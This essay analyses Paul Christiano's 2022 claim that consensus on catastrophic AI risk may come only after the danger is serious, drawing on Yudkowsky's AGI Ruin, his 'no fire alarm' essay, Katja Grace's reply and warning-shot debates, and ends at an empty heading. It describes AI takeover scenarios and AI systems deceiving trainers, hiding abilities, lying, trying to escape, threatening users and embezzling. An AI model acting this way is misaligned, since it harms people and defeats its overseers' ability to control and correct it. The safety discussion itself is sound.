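# Paul Christiano's agreement that there may be no "fire alarm" before dangerous AI

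## The 2022 post and the sentence in it

In June 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a list of points on which he agreed and disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for two decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In the second agreement, Christiano wrote that AI capable of causing a catastrophe might exist soon, and that people would probably not agree on this until such AI already posed a serious danger each year. He added that there would not necessarily be a "fire alarm", meaning a signal after which everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, that danger is near and that nobody will look foolish for acting on it.

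That is a forecast, and events since 2022 are relevant to it. By late 2026, Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover within a year is closer to 10% than 1%.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though the boundary is loose. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a later essay by a writer who shares Yudkowsky's view, describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics or category theory even though evolution never selected for either. The writer expects AI with this ability to outperform people as soon as anyone can build it, or very soon after.

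Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. Christiano's first agreement is about losing control, through AI "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity", which people might survive. In the discussion under the post, he estimated the risk of this at "more like 20% than 99.99%" and thought extinction somewhat less likely.

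### The two authors in 2022

Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI from doing harm. By his own count, he had been working on the problem for twenty-one years. He and his colleagues had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown. By 2022 he was saying bluntly that he thought humanity was on course to lose.

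Christiano came to the subject through machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he wrote in 2016 with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and three others, appears in AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022). In 2022 he headed the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. There he focused on cases "where almost every factor works out against us", as he puts it in the post. He did not think those cases were the most likely, and he believed that "easier worlds" accounted for a good part of humanity's chances. He therefore worked on roughly the scenarios that Yudkowsky expected, but thought humanity was much more likely to escape them.

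### What Christiano was answering

The post responded to *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which Yudkowsky published on the discussion site LessWrong on 5 June 2022. It has a preamble and 43 numbered points, and Yudkowsky calls it "a poorly organized list of individual rants". He concludes that AGI built by anything like current methods will very probably kill everyone.

Yudkowsky first argues that AI will not stop at the human level. His example is AlphaZero, which surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He says a system far more capable than people could overpower them without needing their infrastructure. He imagines one that emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, gets proteins back, and persuades somebody to mix them, producing microscopic machines that kill everyone at once.

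From this he concludes that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a failure then leaves nobody to try again. He says most of the danger comes from this requirement. Developers also cannot delay the attempt for long, because he thinks that within two years of the leading developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. In his view, the first developer to gain it must therefore use the AI for a "pivotal act", a single step large enough to prevent everyone else from building a lethal AI.

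The long middle part of *AGI Ruin* gives technical reasons why developers will fail at this. They have to train a system while it is still too weak to kill them, and good behaviour learned then may not carry over to dangerous conditions. Training on outward behaviour does not determine what goals a system has internally. Nobody can read a neural network well enough to see whether it is planning something. The last part criticises the field of AI safety, which Yudkowsky thinks is making no real progress and has no plan.

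The preamble contains two qualifications that are easy to miss because of its tone. Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, so he does not claim that the problem is impossible in principle. He also sets a very low bar for success, and would accept a powerful AGI with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a reader's reorganised version, reduces this to the rule that an AI is aligned if it does not cause an existential catastrophe. That is far weaker than the usual sense of "aligned", so when Yudkowsky calls alignment lethally difficult, he means that even survival is out of reach on the present course.

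### How the reply is built

Christiano answered two weeks later with a post he describes as partly a response to *AGI Ruin*, not exhaustive, and "written in the same rambling style". It has 19 numbered agreements, 27 disagreements, and then a shorter set of remarks headed "My take on Eliezer's takes".

Christiano said in the discussion that the agreements include many of the claims most relevant to urgency, and that he put them first partly so that nobody would think he was arguing that everything was fine. He accepts that powerful AI has a good chance of taking control from humanity, possibly in an abrupt "coup" with little opportunity for resistance. He also accepts that the step from AI with a large impact on the world to a world transformed beyond recognition will more likely take years than decades, and might take months. He thinks that many projects meant to help with alignment miss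 the key difficulties, and that no current plan is particularly likely to work without a lot of revision.

Christiano introduces the disagreements with a bracketed note, "Mostly stated without argument," and repeatedly uses the word "overconfident" in them. Many concern how AI will develop. Yudkowsky strongly expects sharp gains in capability, while Christiano expects AI systems to get better at research gradually and to help with alignment research in small ways well before they could double the pace of AI research. He agrees that there is only one first critical try, but thinks people can learn from experiments and failures before it. He calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He finds Yudkowsky "unreasonably pessimistic" about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and mostly ignorant of the state of the field.

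In his closing remarks, Christiano makes that complaint more general, writing that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but "makes confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". He argues that if twenty years of evidence supported Yudkowsky's intuitions, they ought to yield better predictions than other people's, and he offers to compete with Yudkowsky on any questions Yudkowsky likes. He compares the disagreement to one between two mathematicians who have opposite hunches about a theorem, both formed by years of proving similar theorems. They would still need to look for a proof to settle it.

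### Agreement 2

In a two-sentence item, Christiano writes that dangerous systems "could plausibly exist soon" and that "there likely won't be a strong consensus about this fact" before they pose "a meaningful existential risk per year". He adds that "there is not necessarily any 'fire alarm.'"

Christiano gives no argument for this claim. He does not say why consensus should lag, whose consensus he means, or how large a yearly risk counts as meaningful. His note about missing arguments appears only above the disagreements, but it applies equally here. This is thin by the standard of his own closing remarks, though less unfair than it sounds, because the agreements are addressed to someone who already holds the view, and Christiano hedges this one ("plausibly", "likely", "not necessarily") where he faults Yudkowsky for not hedging. In a later review under *Where I agree and disagree with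 Eliezer*, one reader thought the post showed that "just stating your beliefs" could be useful even without much justification, since most people working on the problem held views closer to Christiano's than to Yudkowsky's and had lacked a clear statement to point to.

Two nearby items come close to giving a reason for agreement 2, though Christiano does not connect either of them to it. In agreement 6 he observes that even people who think about AI accidents drift towards risks that seem "more realistic and less sci fi" and are much less likely to be existential. He finds it very possible that this will not change until after existing AI systems pose an existential risk, which is nearly the same forecast as agreement 2. In agreement 9 he notes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failure will not force anyone to deal with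 the problem until it is too late.

In agreement 3, Christiano says that even with a consensus, there is a good chance that the world would respond "in a totally unproductive way". In 2019 he had been 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to a novel challenge with very large stakes, and COVID had lowered his confidence (agreement 13). So he did not assume that a timely consensus would be enough to prevent disaster.

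Christiano has edited the post since publishing it. In the text that accompanies the audio version, agreement 1 calls AI disempowering humanity "a much easier failure mode than killing everyone with destructive physical technologies". The current text calls it "a much more likely failure mode than humanity killing ourselves" with such technologies. The audio wording could be read as comparing two things that an AI might do to people, while the current wording clearly compares an AI takeover with people destroying themselves. Christiano also retracted part of disagreement 22, the claim that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it had a superhuman understanding of much of the world. A commenter objected that this was a high bar if taken literally, and Christiano replied that his claim was incorrect. That part is now marked "retracted".

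Agreement 2 reads the same in both versions. The commenter who caught the mistake in disagreement 22 went through the whole list, agreed with almost all of it, and commented on agreements 14, 16 and 17 but not on this one. Another reader disputed agreement 3, arguing that governments' first responses to COVID had ranged from incompetent in the United States to competent in Taiwan, and that there was a decent chance of a somewhat productive response to AI as well. People who read this kind of post in 2022 seem to have accepted agreement 2. But they would be expected to favor it anyway, so their silence is weak evidence that it is true.

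Agreement 2 does not match any of the 43 points in *AGI Ruin*, the list to which the post responds. The phrase "fire alarm" does not occur in the list, and Yudkowsky does not predict there whether a broad consensus will form before the danger arrives. The nearest passages make other claims. In point 1 he warns that events will not, by default, unfold on a timescale that makes it easy to react. Points 13 and 14 concern what developers will be able to observe in their systems. He argues that many alignment problems will not show themselves in systems too weak to be dangerous, and that some may first appear only in fully dangerous ones. In point 37 he says that young scientists normally start out optimistic and let reality correct them, which is no use when the first major failure kills everybody. Point 43 comes closest in spirit, but it is a complaint about how researchers behave now. He says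 that people who raise a planet-killing problem meet "an uncomfortable shrug" and a wish to wait for experimental evidence.

Christiano can hardly have been endorsing Yudkowsky's point 13 in agreement 2, although it is the most tempting match, because he rejects it in disagreement 16. There he calls the thinking behind point 13 "misleading or wrong". His example is an AI that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. Yudkowsky had presented this as a problem that appears at the superintelligent level, but Christiano thinks that people can study it in advance. He thought that researchers could foresee much of the trouble, but doubted that people would agree about it in time.

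Christiano is almost certainly agreeing with Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Agreement 2 does not name the essay, but Christiano puts "fire alarm" in quotation marks, and his post is addressed to Yudkowsky. Any argument for agreement 2 is in that essay.

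## Why Yudkowsky argued that no fire alarm would come

Yudkowsky published the essay in October 2017 to answer people who thought AGI was too distant for anyone to do useful alignment work yet. He argued that, in practice, they were waiting for some unspecified later event that would make it clear to everyone that AGI was near. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that people would start preparing at once if astronomers spotted aliens who would land in thirty years. Yudkowsky spent most of the essay explaining why he thought the event would never come.

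### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky begins with an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, and others sat in groups of three with no actors. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with actors. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

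These figures match the original results, though the group figure is easy to misread. The 38% is the share of groups in which at least one person reported the smoke (three of eight). If each of the three people in a group had an independent 75% chance of reporting it, that share would be about 98% (1 − 0.25³). Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, give the 38% as a share of participants, but only 3 of the 24 people in those groups (about 13%) reported the smoke.

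Yudkowsky explains the result by pluralistic ignorance. Each person privately worries but tries to look calm while checking on the others, who are doing the same, so everyone concludes that nothing is wrong. In an earlier post, *Bystander Apathy*, he also named diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes that someone else will step up first. He leaves that out in 2017. The omission matters because a signal that everyone recognised would end pluralistic ignorance, but people could still hope that somebody else would act.

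He also called the size of the effect "blatant" and expected it to survive psychology's replication crisis. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants, mostly about whether people help in emergencies, and found a more moderate effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when people perceived the situation as dangerous, which the researchers thought was because people recognise such emergencies faster and more clearly. This supports Yudkowsky's argument, because he thinks the danger from AI will never be clear.

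He then argues that a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. He infers this from the fact that people walk out for alarms but sit through smoke coming under a door, even though smoke is better evidence of a fire. He could not recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a fire. He thinks people who stay in the smoke are afraid of looking foolish and mistake that fear for doubt about whether there is a fire.

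### Why the signs of AGI would be arguable

Yudkowsky does not deny that there will be smoke. He says that people will always be able to dispute what it means.

One reason is that even inventors misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when that was correct, but he argues that both situations feel the same to the speaker, because the phrase only expresses that they do not see how to do it.

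A reader of the essay put this more exactly with a twenty-sided die. Someone rolling until a 1 comes up expects to need twenty more rolls, and this stays true right up to the roll that succeeds. The forecast is sound but gives no warning. Similarly, if AGI depends on a discovery with a 5% chance of arriving each year, the expected wait stays at twenty years until the year it arrives. This supports Yudkowsky's conclusion, though it gives less reason to fault the experts than his own argument does. But it assumes a constant yearly chance, which anyone who expects gradual progress will doubt.

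Yudkowsky also argued that the timing of AGI depends on the people who know most, so someone outside the leading project learns little from their own sense of how much is missing. By the last few months, Fermi could see how to build his reactor, but Yudkowsky supposes that it still felt fifty years off to most people while it was running in a squash court at the University of Chicago. One reader, who worked on applications of machine learning and thought AGI was further off than Yudkowsky did, objected that seeing no sign of a secret breakthrough is still weak evidence against one. The reader did not dispute the main claim about fire alarms.

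Experts also judge the future by their present tools. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything that the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. But researchers at the frontier are always working on whatever is hard just then, so their own work never starts to feel easy, and they cannot use a feeling of ease as a signal.

Yudkowsky suspected that most confident forecasts about AGI were not based on any model of progress. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, they tentatively gave two answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which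 a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored between 50 and 60%, and one reached about 70% soon afterwards. The Winograd prediction had not failed when Yudkowsky wrote, but he took the silence as evidence that the panel could rule out little.

He also cited a survey of 352 machine learning researchers by Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. A different random group, asked about automating every occupation, gave even odds of it happening within 121 years. Yudkowsky attributed the gap partly to a social sense of which answers were desirable. One commenter attributed it to earlier questions in the survey, and another confirmed that they had been asked. The second group had first answered questions about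 four particular occupations and about one they expected to be automated especially late, so they had reason to put "all occupations" later still. The gap suggests that the respondents had no settled view, but it is weak evidence that they were giving socially desirable answers.

Yudkowsky argues that milestones do not settle the question either, because the first impressive tasks AI masters will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Anyone can therefore conclude from a success that the task was easier than it seemed. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess that well without general methods. Yudkowsky took the Go program AlphaGo more seriously because its methods looked fairly general, and he changed his mind about how far existing techniques would go. But a sceptic could still say that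 Go had turned out to be easier than expected. He says we would need statistics from a thousand Earths to know whether a machine Go champion reliably comes ten years before AGI.

Finally, he considers what leading researchers had said would convince them. By his account, they would have to see how to build AGI with their current tools, find that their work no longer felt difficult, or meet an AI that impressed them in ways that still felt magical. He thinks these signs arrive only with AGI itself. A later commenter pointed out that ChatGPT already seemed pretty smart in conversation, which Yudkowsky had treated as equivalent to being an AGI. This is a fair objection, because one of his signs seems to have come early. But that sign did not work as an alarm, since people could still dispute what it meant.

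### The conclusion and the law of continued failure

Yudkowsky concludes, "So there isn't going to be a fire alarm. Period." The only exception he allows is an AGI that is already running. He expects experts to disagree into the last months, and prestigious lab heads to still be writing articles that argue against worrying about extinction. He thinks any public panic would be a coincidence, perhaps caused by a Hollywood film.

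Elsewhere in the essay he is less absolute. He says that common knowledge will "almost surely" not appear, and admits that some future surprise might change the situation in a way he cannot foresee. His reasons support this softer version better. He can consistently say that nobody can predict the course of AI and that people will therefore keep disagreeing about it, but flight, fission and a conference panel are limited evidence for a claim as certain as "Period."

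He also doubts that a shock would make institutions competent. His example is a country that protects each person's bank accounts with a nine-digit number stored in plain text. He says such a country will not correct course after thieves steal a hundred million of these numbers, because a country able to learn from the theft would not have made the mistake. He calls this the "law of continued failure". He had seen something similar among MIRI's donors, where people who planned to give "next year" were quite often still putting it off a year later.

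Yudkowsky suggests a thought experiment for readers who still want to wait. He asks them to suppose that they give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and feel too uncertain to act. He then asks them to imagine that everyone else gives it the same chance and agrees on what to do. If acting now feels much easier, their uncertainty was not really about the date.

### Grace's objection

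Katja Grace (2021) replied to the essay in *Beyond fire alarms*. She agrees with about half of it and is agnostic about whether AGI will have a fire alarm. She objects that people do not usually escape danger through such alarms, even in fires.

She points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rings, and people sitting with actors stay in the room anyway. Her other evidence is mostly anecdotes and tweets, but better studies support her view. Leytem and Stark (2016), in *The Role of Social Influence on How Residence Hall Inhabitants Respond*, found that a quarter of the residents they surveyed reported ignoring fire alarms. All of them said they were likely to watch how other people reacted.

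Kinateder and Warren set off a fire alarm while each of 150 people did a sham matching task, half of them in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy. Of the 50 people who were alone, 26 left. Only 9 of 50 left when an actor beside them ignored the alarm, and 38 of 50 left when the actor walked out. The differences were larger in the real room, where the published odds ratios imply that 17 of 25 left when alone, 3 of 25 when the actor stayed and 23 of 25 when the actor left.

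That is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's account. If an alarm made it common knowledge that leaving was acceptable, one calm companion should not be able to keep most people in the room. The companion was an actor, however, and Fischer and colleagues found that uninformed bystanders inhibit people less than actors do. Grace explains that common knowledge is fragile here because anyone who has seen people ignore an alarm knows that others may not treat it as a reason to leave. It is then no longer true that everyone knows that everyone knows leaving is acceptable. She thinks real alarms help in more ordinary ways: they wake people up, they give a cautious person something impersonal to cite as their reason for leaving, and in places like dormitories, someone in authority insists that people leave.

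She also questions whether embarrassment explains the original experiment. Latané and Darley favoured the idea that people who see others relaxed do not interpret the smoke as dangerous. The students who had not reported it said they had taken it for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. In another of the pair's experiments, people who overheard a seizure were less likely to help if they thought others could hear it too, even though those others could not see how they responded. Diffusion of responsibility, which Yudkowsky left out, explains that result more easily than fear of looking foolish does.

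Grace describes a gradual process rather than a single signal. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and agrees, a third gets up to look, and concern grows or fades. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. Her historical examples include damage to the ozone layer. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have prompted national bans on the chemicals responsible, but only after smaller groups had worried and investigated. Scientists' concern about recombinant DNA, which is made by splicing genetic material together, also spread from a few people despite opposition and led to the Asilomar conference on its risks. She offers these examples tentatively, from limited knowledge.

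The best reply in the comments accepts that natural alarms are rare and says that this is the problem. The commenter saw very little evidence that people coordinate well before a disaster without some way of creating common knowledge, and cited Covid-19, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and global warming. On this view, gradual concern is real but may be too slow. The ozone and DNA cases do not answer this objection, because they show only that gradual concern is sometimes fast enough. In a footnote, Grace herself suspects that the time for coordinated action on AI will come too late, and Christiano wrote something similar a year later.

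If Grace is right, Yudkowsky's forecast could still hold, but much of the psychology he based it on would be wrong. There may still be no single event that makes everyone realize at once that it is time to act, but people's attitudes can change before dangerous AI arrives, and people can make concern grow faster. Grace stresses that people build fire alarms, and she suggests choosing measurable thresholds for AI in advance and getting authorities to agree on what to do when a system crosses them. A reader of the 2017 essay had similarly suggested that people respond to alarms because schools drilled them as children, so even a fairly arbitrary milestone might work if people had trained for it.

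### Warning shots

A warning shot is an incident, short of catastrophe, in which an AI system visibly does something dangerous. It becomes a fire alarm only if people agree on what it means, so there could be many warning shots without an alarm. A fire alarm also doesn't require an incident. Grace thinks Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was arguably more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because somebody else had taken responsibility for judging the danger.

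Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares discuss such incidents in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer "Maybe", but think the incidents are unlikely to be clear. They recall that around 2010 some people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI models have since done both in tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as "a collective shrug". The early cases were easy to dismiss because they were rare and happened in contrived laboratory settings. Yudkowsky and Soares expect each slightly worse case to be old news by the time it happens.

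They also see a problem with waiting for something bigger. A superintelligence that could kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt and leave people time to respond, so a disaster that people survive would almost certainly involve a weaker system. People could then blame something else. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that the lesson was to build better AI to defend against pandemics. This argument depends on a wide gap between AI that people can stop and AI that they cannot. If progress is gradual, some failures could come from systems much closer to the dangerous ones and be harder to explain away.

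Even a clear shock might not produce a sensible response. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Covid-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as its cause. They contrast this with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded. The law of continued failure therefore has an exception, because an organisation can learn from a disaster if it was already close to doing the job properly. They think AI companies are nowhere near that point.

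Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence, even if the AI responsible was nothing like a superintelligence. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. Politicians could use an AI disaster in the same way, but only if enough of them had prepared beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares now say that there "isn't necessarily" going to be a clear alarm later. This is much weaker than "Period" and almost the same as Christiano's earlier wording.

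## What Christiano's sentence claims and how it differs from Yudkowsky's

Christiano's 2022 claim (agreement 2) was weaker than Yudkowsky's 2017 claim and partly about a different subject.

### The wording

"Could plausibly exist soon" describes a possibility. In the comments under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano gave numbers for a related event, a singularity, meaning change so fast that, for example, the economy doubles every year or two. He guessed that there was about a 15% chance of this by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. AI that could cause a catastrophe would presumably exist by then, so he should have given it at least a 15% chance of existing by 2030. Someone can call an event with a 15% chance plausible and still expect it not to happen. His figures imply a yearly chance of about 2% up to 2030 and a little over 3% in the following decade, so he was not treating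 the yearly chance of AGI as constant.

The consensus in agreement 2 is about "this fact", which strictly means the fact that such systems could plausibly exist soon. On that reading, people would only have to agree that dangerous AI might arrive soon, not that it has arrived or probably will. This makes the forecast bolder than it looks, because Christiano is saying that people will probably fail to agree even on that until the danger is already serious. Most readers probably take the consensus more loosely, as agreement that dangerous AI exists or is near. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of dangerous AI within a few years might belong to the consensus on the strict reading but not on the loose one.

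The consensus could be among AI researchers, governments or the public, and each group could reach one without the others. One blogger, listing ways a fire alarm might happen, set the threshold at 90% of AI researchers sounding more worried than a particular author on AI did at the time. Christiano says in the comments that many people hope to establish "sufficient consensus" to delay AGI deployment by six months to two years if things look risky, though he would not call this a plan. This weaker consensus might take only a few companies and governments, so it could form while most people still disagreed.

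"Until" rules out an early consensus but does not imply a late one. "Not necessarily" is even weaker, because it is compatible with either a 10% or a 90% chance of a fire alarm. An alarm tomorrow would not show that Christiano was wrong.

The forecast about consensus would be wrong if a strong consensus formed well before AI became dangerous. Confirming it is much harder, because that requires first establishing that AI poses a meaningful yearly risk, and people who disagree about the risk will disagree about whether this has been established. In disagreement 23, Christiano complains that Yudkowsky's predictions "only kick in at some later point", making Yudkowsky's track record impossible to assess, and the same complaint partly applies to Christiano's own agreement 2.

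### Risk per year

If the risk of an existential catastrophe is p in each year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of a catastrophe at some point in those years is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At 1% a year, for example, the total risk over ten years is about 9.6%. If the risk changes from year to year, the total is one minus the product of each year's chance of survival.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% in the first year, 0.5% in the second, 2% in the third and 5% in the fourth, and that a strong consensus arrives at the end of the fourth year. The chance of a catastrophe before then is 1 − (0.999 × 0.995 × 0.98 × 0.95), or about 7.5%. It would be about 2.6% if the consensus came a year earlier, and about 12% if it came a year later and the risk stayed at 5%. When risk is rising, most of the harm from a late consensus comes from the last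 year or two of delay.

The example also assumes that the risk stops as soon as people agree about it, which Christiano does not believe. A consensus that led to no effective action would leave the yearly risk unchanged.

How late the consensus is depends on how large a risk counts as meaningful. In the example, it came more than two years late if the threshold is 0.5%, and about a year late if the threshold is 5%. Christiano's late-2026 estimate for AI takeover can be called meaningful without settling on an exact threshold.

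### How the two forecasts differ

Yudkowsky's claim is absolute ("Period") and Christiano's is hedged ("not necessarily"), so one clear alarm would have refuted the 2017 essay but not agreement 2. They also predicted disagreement about different things. Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about when AGI will arrive, which he expected experts to dispute into the last months, while Christiano's sentence is about catastrophic risk.

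If almost every researcher came to agree that AGI was two years away, and most of them expected it to be safe, Yudkowsky would be wrong about the experts, but Christiano could still be right. If researchers instead kept arguing about whether AGI was five years away or thirty, but agreed early on that less general systems might soon be able to cause a catastrophe, that would show that Christiano was wrong, but not that Yudkowsky was.

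A consensus also differs from a fire alarm. People could come to agree gradually, as Grace describes, without any one event that made it acceptable to act. They could even hold the same view without knowing that others did, which would be a consensus without common knowledge. So even if Christiano is right that no alarm will come, he could be wrong that the consensus will be late.

I think the most important difference is in the words "per year".

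Yudkowsky expects the first sufficiently capable misaligned system to kill everyone, leaving no years in which people live alongside dangerous AI and change their minds about it. Christiano's wording allows for such a period. A consensus that formed then would be late but could still prevent the catastrophe. In the comments, Yudkowsky thanked Christiano for a "solid contribution" but did not address this difference.

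### A reconstruction of Christiano's reasons

A reader can assemble a case for agreement 2 from Christiano's other agreements, though the case is a reconstruction and not his own.

In agreement 9, Christiano says that people often settle hard disagreements about method very slowly, by seeing what works and having failures "thrown in our face". Commercial failures may not settle this disagreement in time, so people would have to rely on careful reasoning, which seldom brings everyone to the same view by itself.

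One commenter disagreed with both men about this, arguing that many commercial uses of AI might depend on solving alignment problems, because nobody can deploy a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. The objection is partly right, since a company would have to fix whatever its customers noticed. But it could do that without finding out whether the system would behave well if it had a real chance to take control.

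Other items concern what people pay attention to. In agreement 7, Christiano says that people consistently round the risk of an AI coup down to "more boring stories" that fit what they already believe. In agreement 5, he describes strong social and political pressure to talk about how AI shifts power between people, and he doubts that this will improve. He was speaking partly from experience, since in the comments he called the difficulty of talking about alignment, and the pressure to change the subject, "a pretty central fact" about his work. But in the same comment he said that things were much better than a few years earlier and that he expected further improvement. This is hard to reconcile with agreement 5, and it weakens this part of the case.

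Christiano also thinks it might take less than a year to go from a world where AI is only involved in research to one with "killer robots everywhere" and AI in control of everything. If so, the signs that nobody could dispute would come very late.

His remarks about humanity's competence, in agreements 3 and 13, are weaker evidence for a late consensus than they seem. Governments mostly agreed that there was a pandemic and still handled it badly, which suggests a poor response after a consensus, and only indirectly suggests that the consensus will be late.

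The reconstructed argument doesn't depend on the smoke-filled room experiment or on people being afraid to look foolish, so Grace's criticisms of Yudkowsky's psychological claims do little to weaken it.

### Does it fit with gradual progress?

Christiano expects AI to improve through many visible steps. In disagreement 3, he argues that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so a system that hid its abilities would tend to lose out in training. He concludes that by the time AI can develop molecular nanotechnology, people will have seen systems do something slightly less impressive. Someone who believes this and expects researchers to learn from early failures might also expect people to see the danger coming.

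He partly answers this in disagreement 1. He says researchers can learn from experiments, but reality does not "tell us clearly which analogies are the right ones". He thinks this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" and has a smaller effect on the scientific one. For example, a researcher might show that a small model deceives its trainers, and others could still deny that this is evidence about a much larger model.

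So the two views are consistent but in tension, because more gradual progress would produce more evidence and give people longer to argue about it. Christiano even describes one way a consensus might form, saying in disagreement 5 that aligned AI could reduce the danger by "convincingly demonstrating the risk posed by unaligned AI". One commenter wondered whether such a demonstration would instead make everybody else more eager to build powerful systems.

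Christiano's earlier predictions increase the tension. Before 2022, he predicted that AI employees would embezzle money, AI assistants would threaten and manipulate their users, and AI soldiers would desert. He expected such behaviour to stay rare, but with "periodic high-profile blow-ups" that would be warning shots.

Christiano's 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, helps explain why they might not be enough. The host, Daniel Filan, asked how misaligned AI could be so much worse than a really bad employee. Christiano answered that the comparison was "not that bad", but that machines might come to do virtually all of the important cognitive work. It would be as if "for every flesh and blood human there were 10 bad employees". On this view, the danger comes from how much of the work AI does, and a single embezzlement reveals very little about that. Companies already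 know how to deal with an embezzler, so they could investigate, tighten their controls and keep giving work to AI.

The blogger who set the 90% bar quoted Christiano's prediction and gave a 30% chance that blow-ups of this kind would cause a fire alarm. The blogger gave another 30% chance that several would get a lot of publicity without causing a clear fire alarm, and admitted making up both numbers. The blogger expected true AI employees to cause a few spectacular problems, but too close to the arrival of full human-level AI to give much warning.

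In another online discussion, a participant who assumed gradual progress estimated the chances of various warning shots if nobody had solved the problem by the time AI could cause them. They gave 95% to incidents that mostly damaged a company's reputation, 90% to something comparable to a crime, 60% to a major incident that would be huge news, and 20% to a failed attempt to take over the world. These are also guesses, but they show that someone can expect many warning shots and still doubt that the clearest kind will happen.

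Christiano returned to the subject in a February 2023 workshop talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023). He warned the audience that the talk would be "a little bit on the crazier end", though he thought its subject mattered for how much people should worry about alignment. According to a later commenter, he also said that AI was already pretty close to doing things like threatening users.

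### What commenters objected to

One commenter described their view as roughly what Christiano would think if he expected AI much sooner. Christiano asked whether shorter timelines should change his disagreements with Yudkowsky. The commenter replied that they mostly shouldn't, but that someone who gave a singularity a 50% chance by 2030, instead of 15%, should expect faster progress at the end, less competent governments and "less chance of really useful warning shots".

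The commenter then described what they took to be Christiano's median future. In 2035, people still control huge numbers of cheap, clever AI systems that are not yet an existential threat. Minor disasters have served as warning shots, policymakers have caught up on the arguments, and there are probably international treaties. The singularity is still at least five years away.

If Christiano did expect that, it is hard to reconcile with agreement 2, in which policymakers take the risk seriously before AI poses a meaningful yearly danger. He might have had a different future in mind, or meant agreement 2 mainly for worlds where dangerous AI comes soon. His reply elsewhere in the thread does not settle this. Another reader had asked how a 40% chance of a singularity by 2040 fitted with his claim that transformation would take "years" rather than "decades". Christiano explained that he was counting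 from when AI already had a large impact, such as raising GDP by 10% or automating a significant fraction of knowledge work. He thought its impact in 2022 was very small by that standard.

The reader who cited Taiwan's early response to COVID also cited Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland. This reader argued that the gap between a typical early response and a good one was small enough to show that a bad response is not inevitable. A second commenter replied that COVID was the easier problem because governments had dealt with similar diseases, masks and closed borders were fairly cheap, and a virus cannot plan against the people fighting it. The first reader answered that governments might respond more strongly to AI because it could threaten states themselves, whereas some states had gained power during the pandemic.

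The same reader also suggested that, around the time AI reached human level, governments might erect regulatory barriers and spending on alignment might grow extremely fast. Christiano replied that he and the reader were "broadly on the same page" on both points. This qualifies agreement 3, since he accepted a decent chance that the world would respond somewhat productively. It qualifies agreement 2 much less, because a reaction that begins when AI reaches human level could easily come late.

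### How later readers have used it

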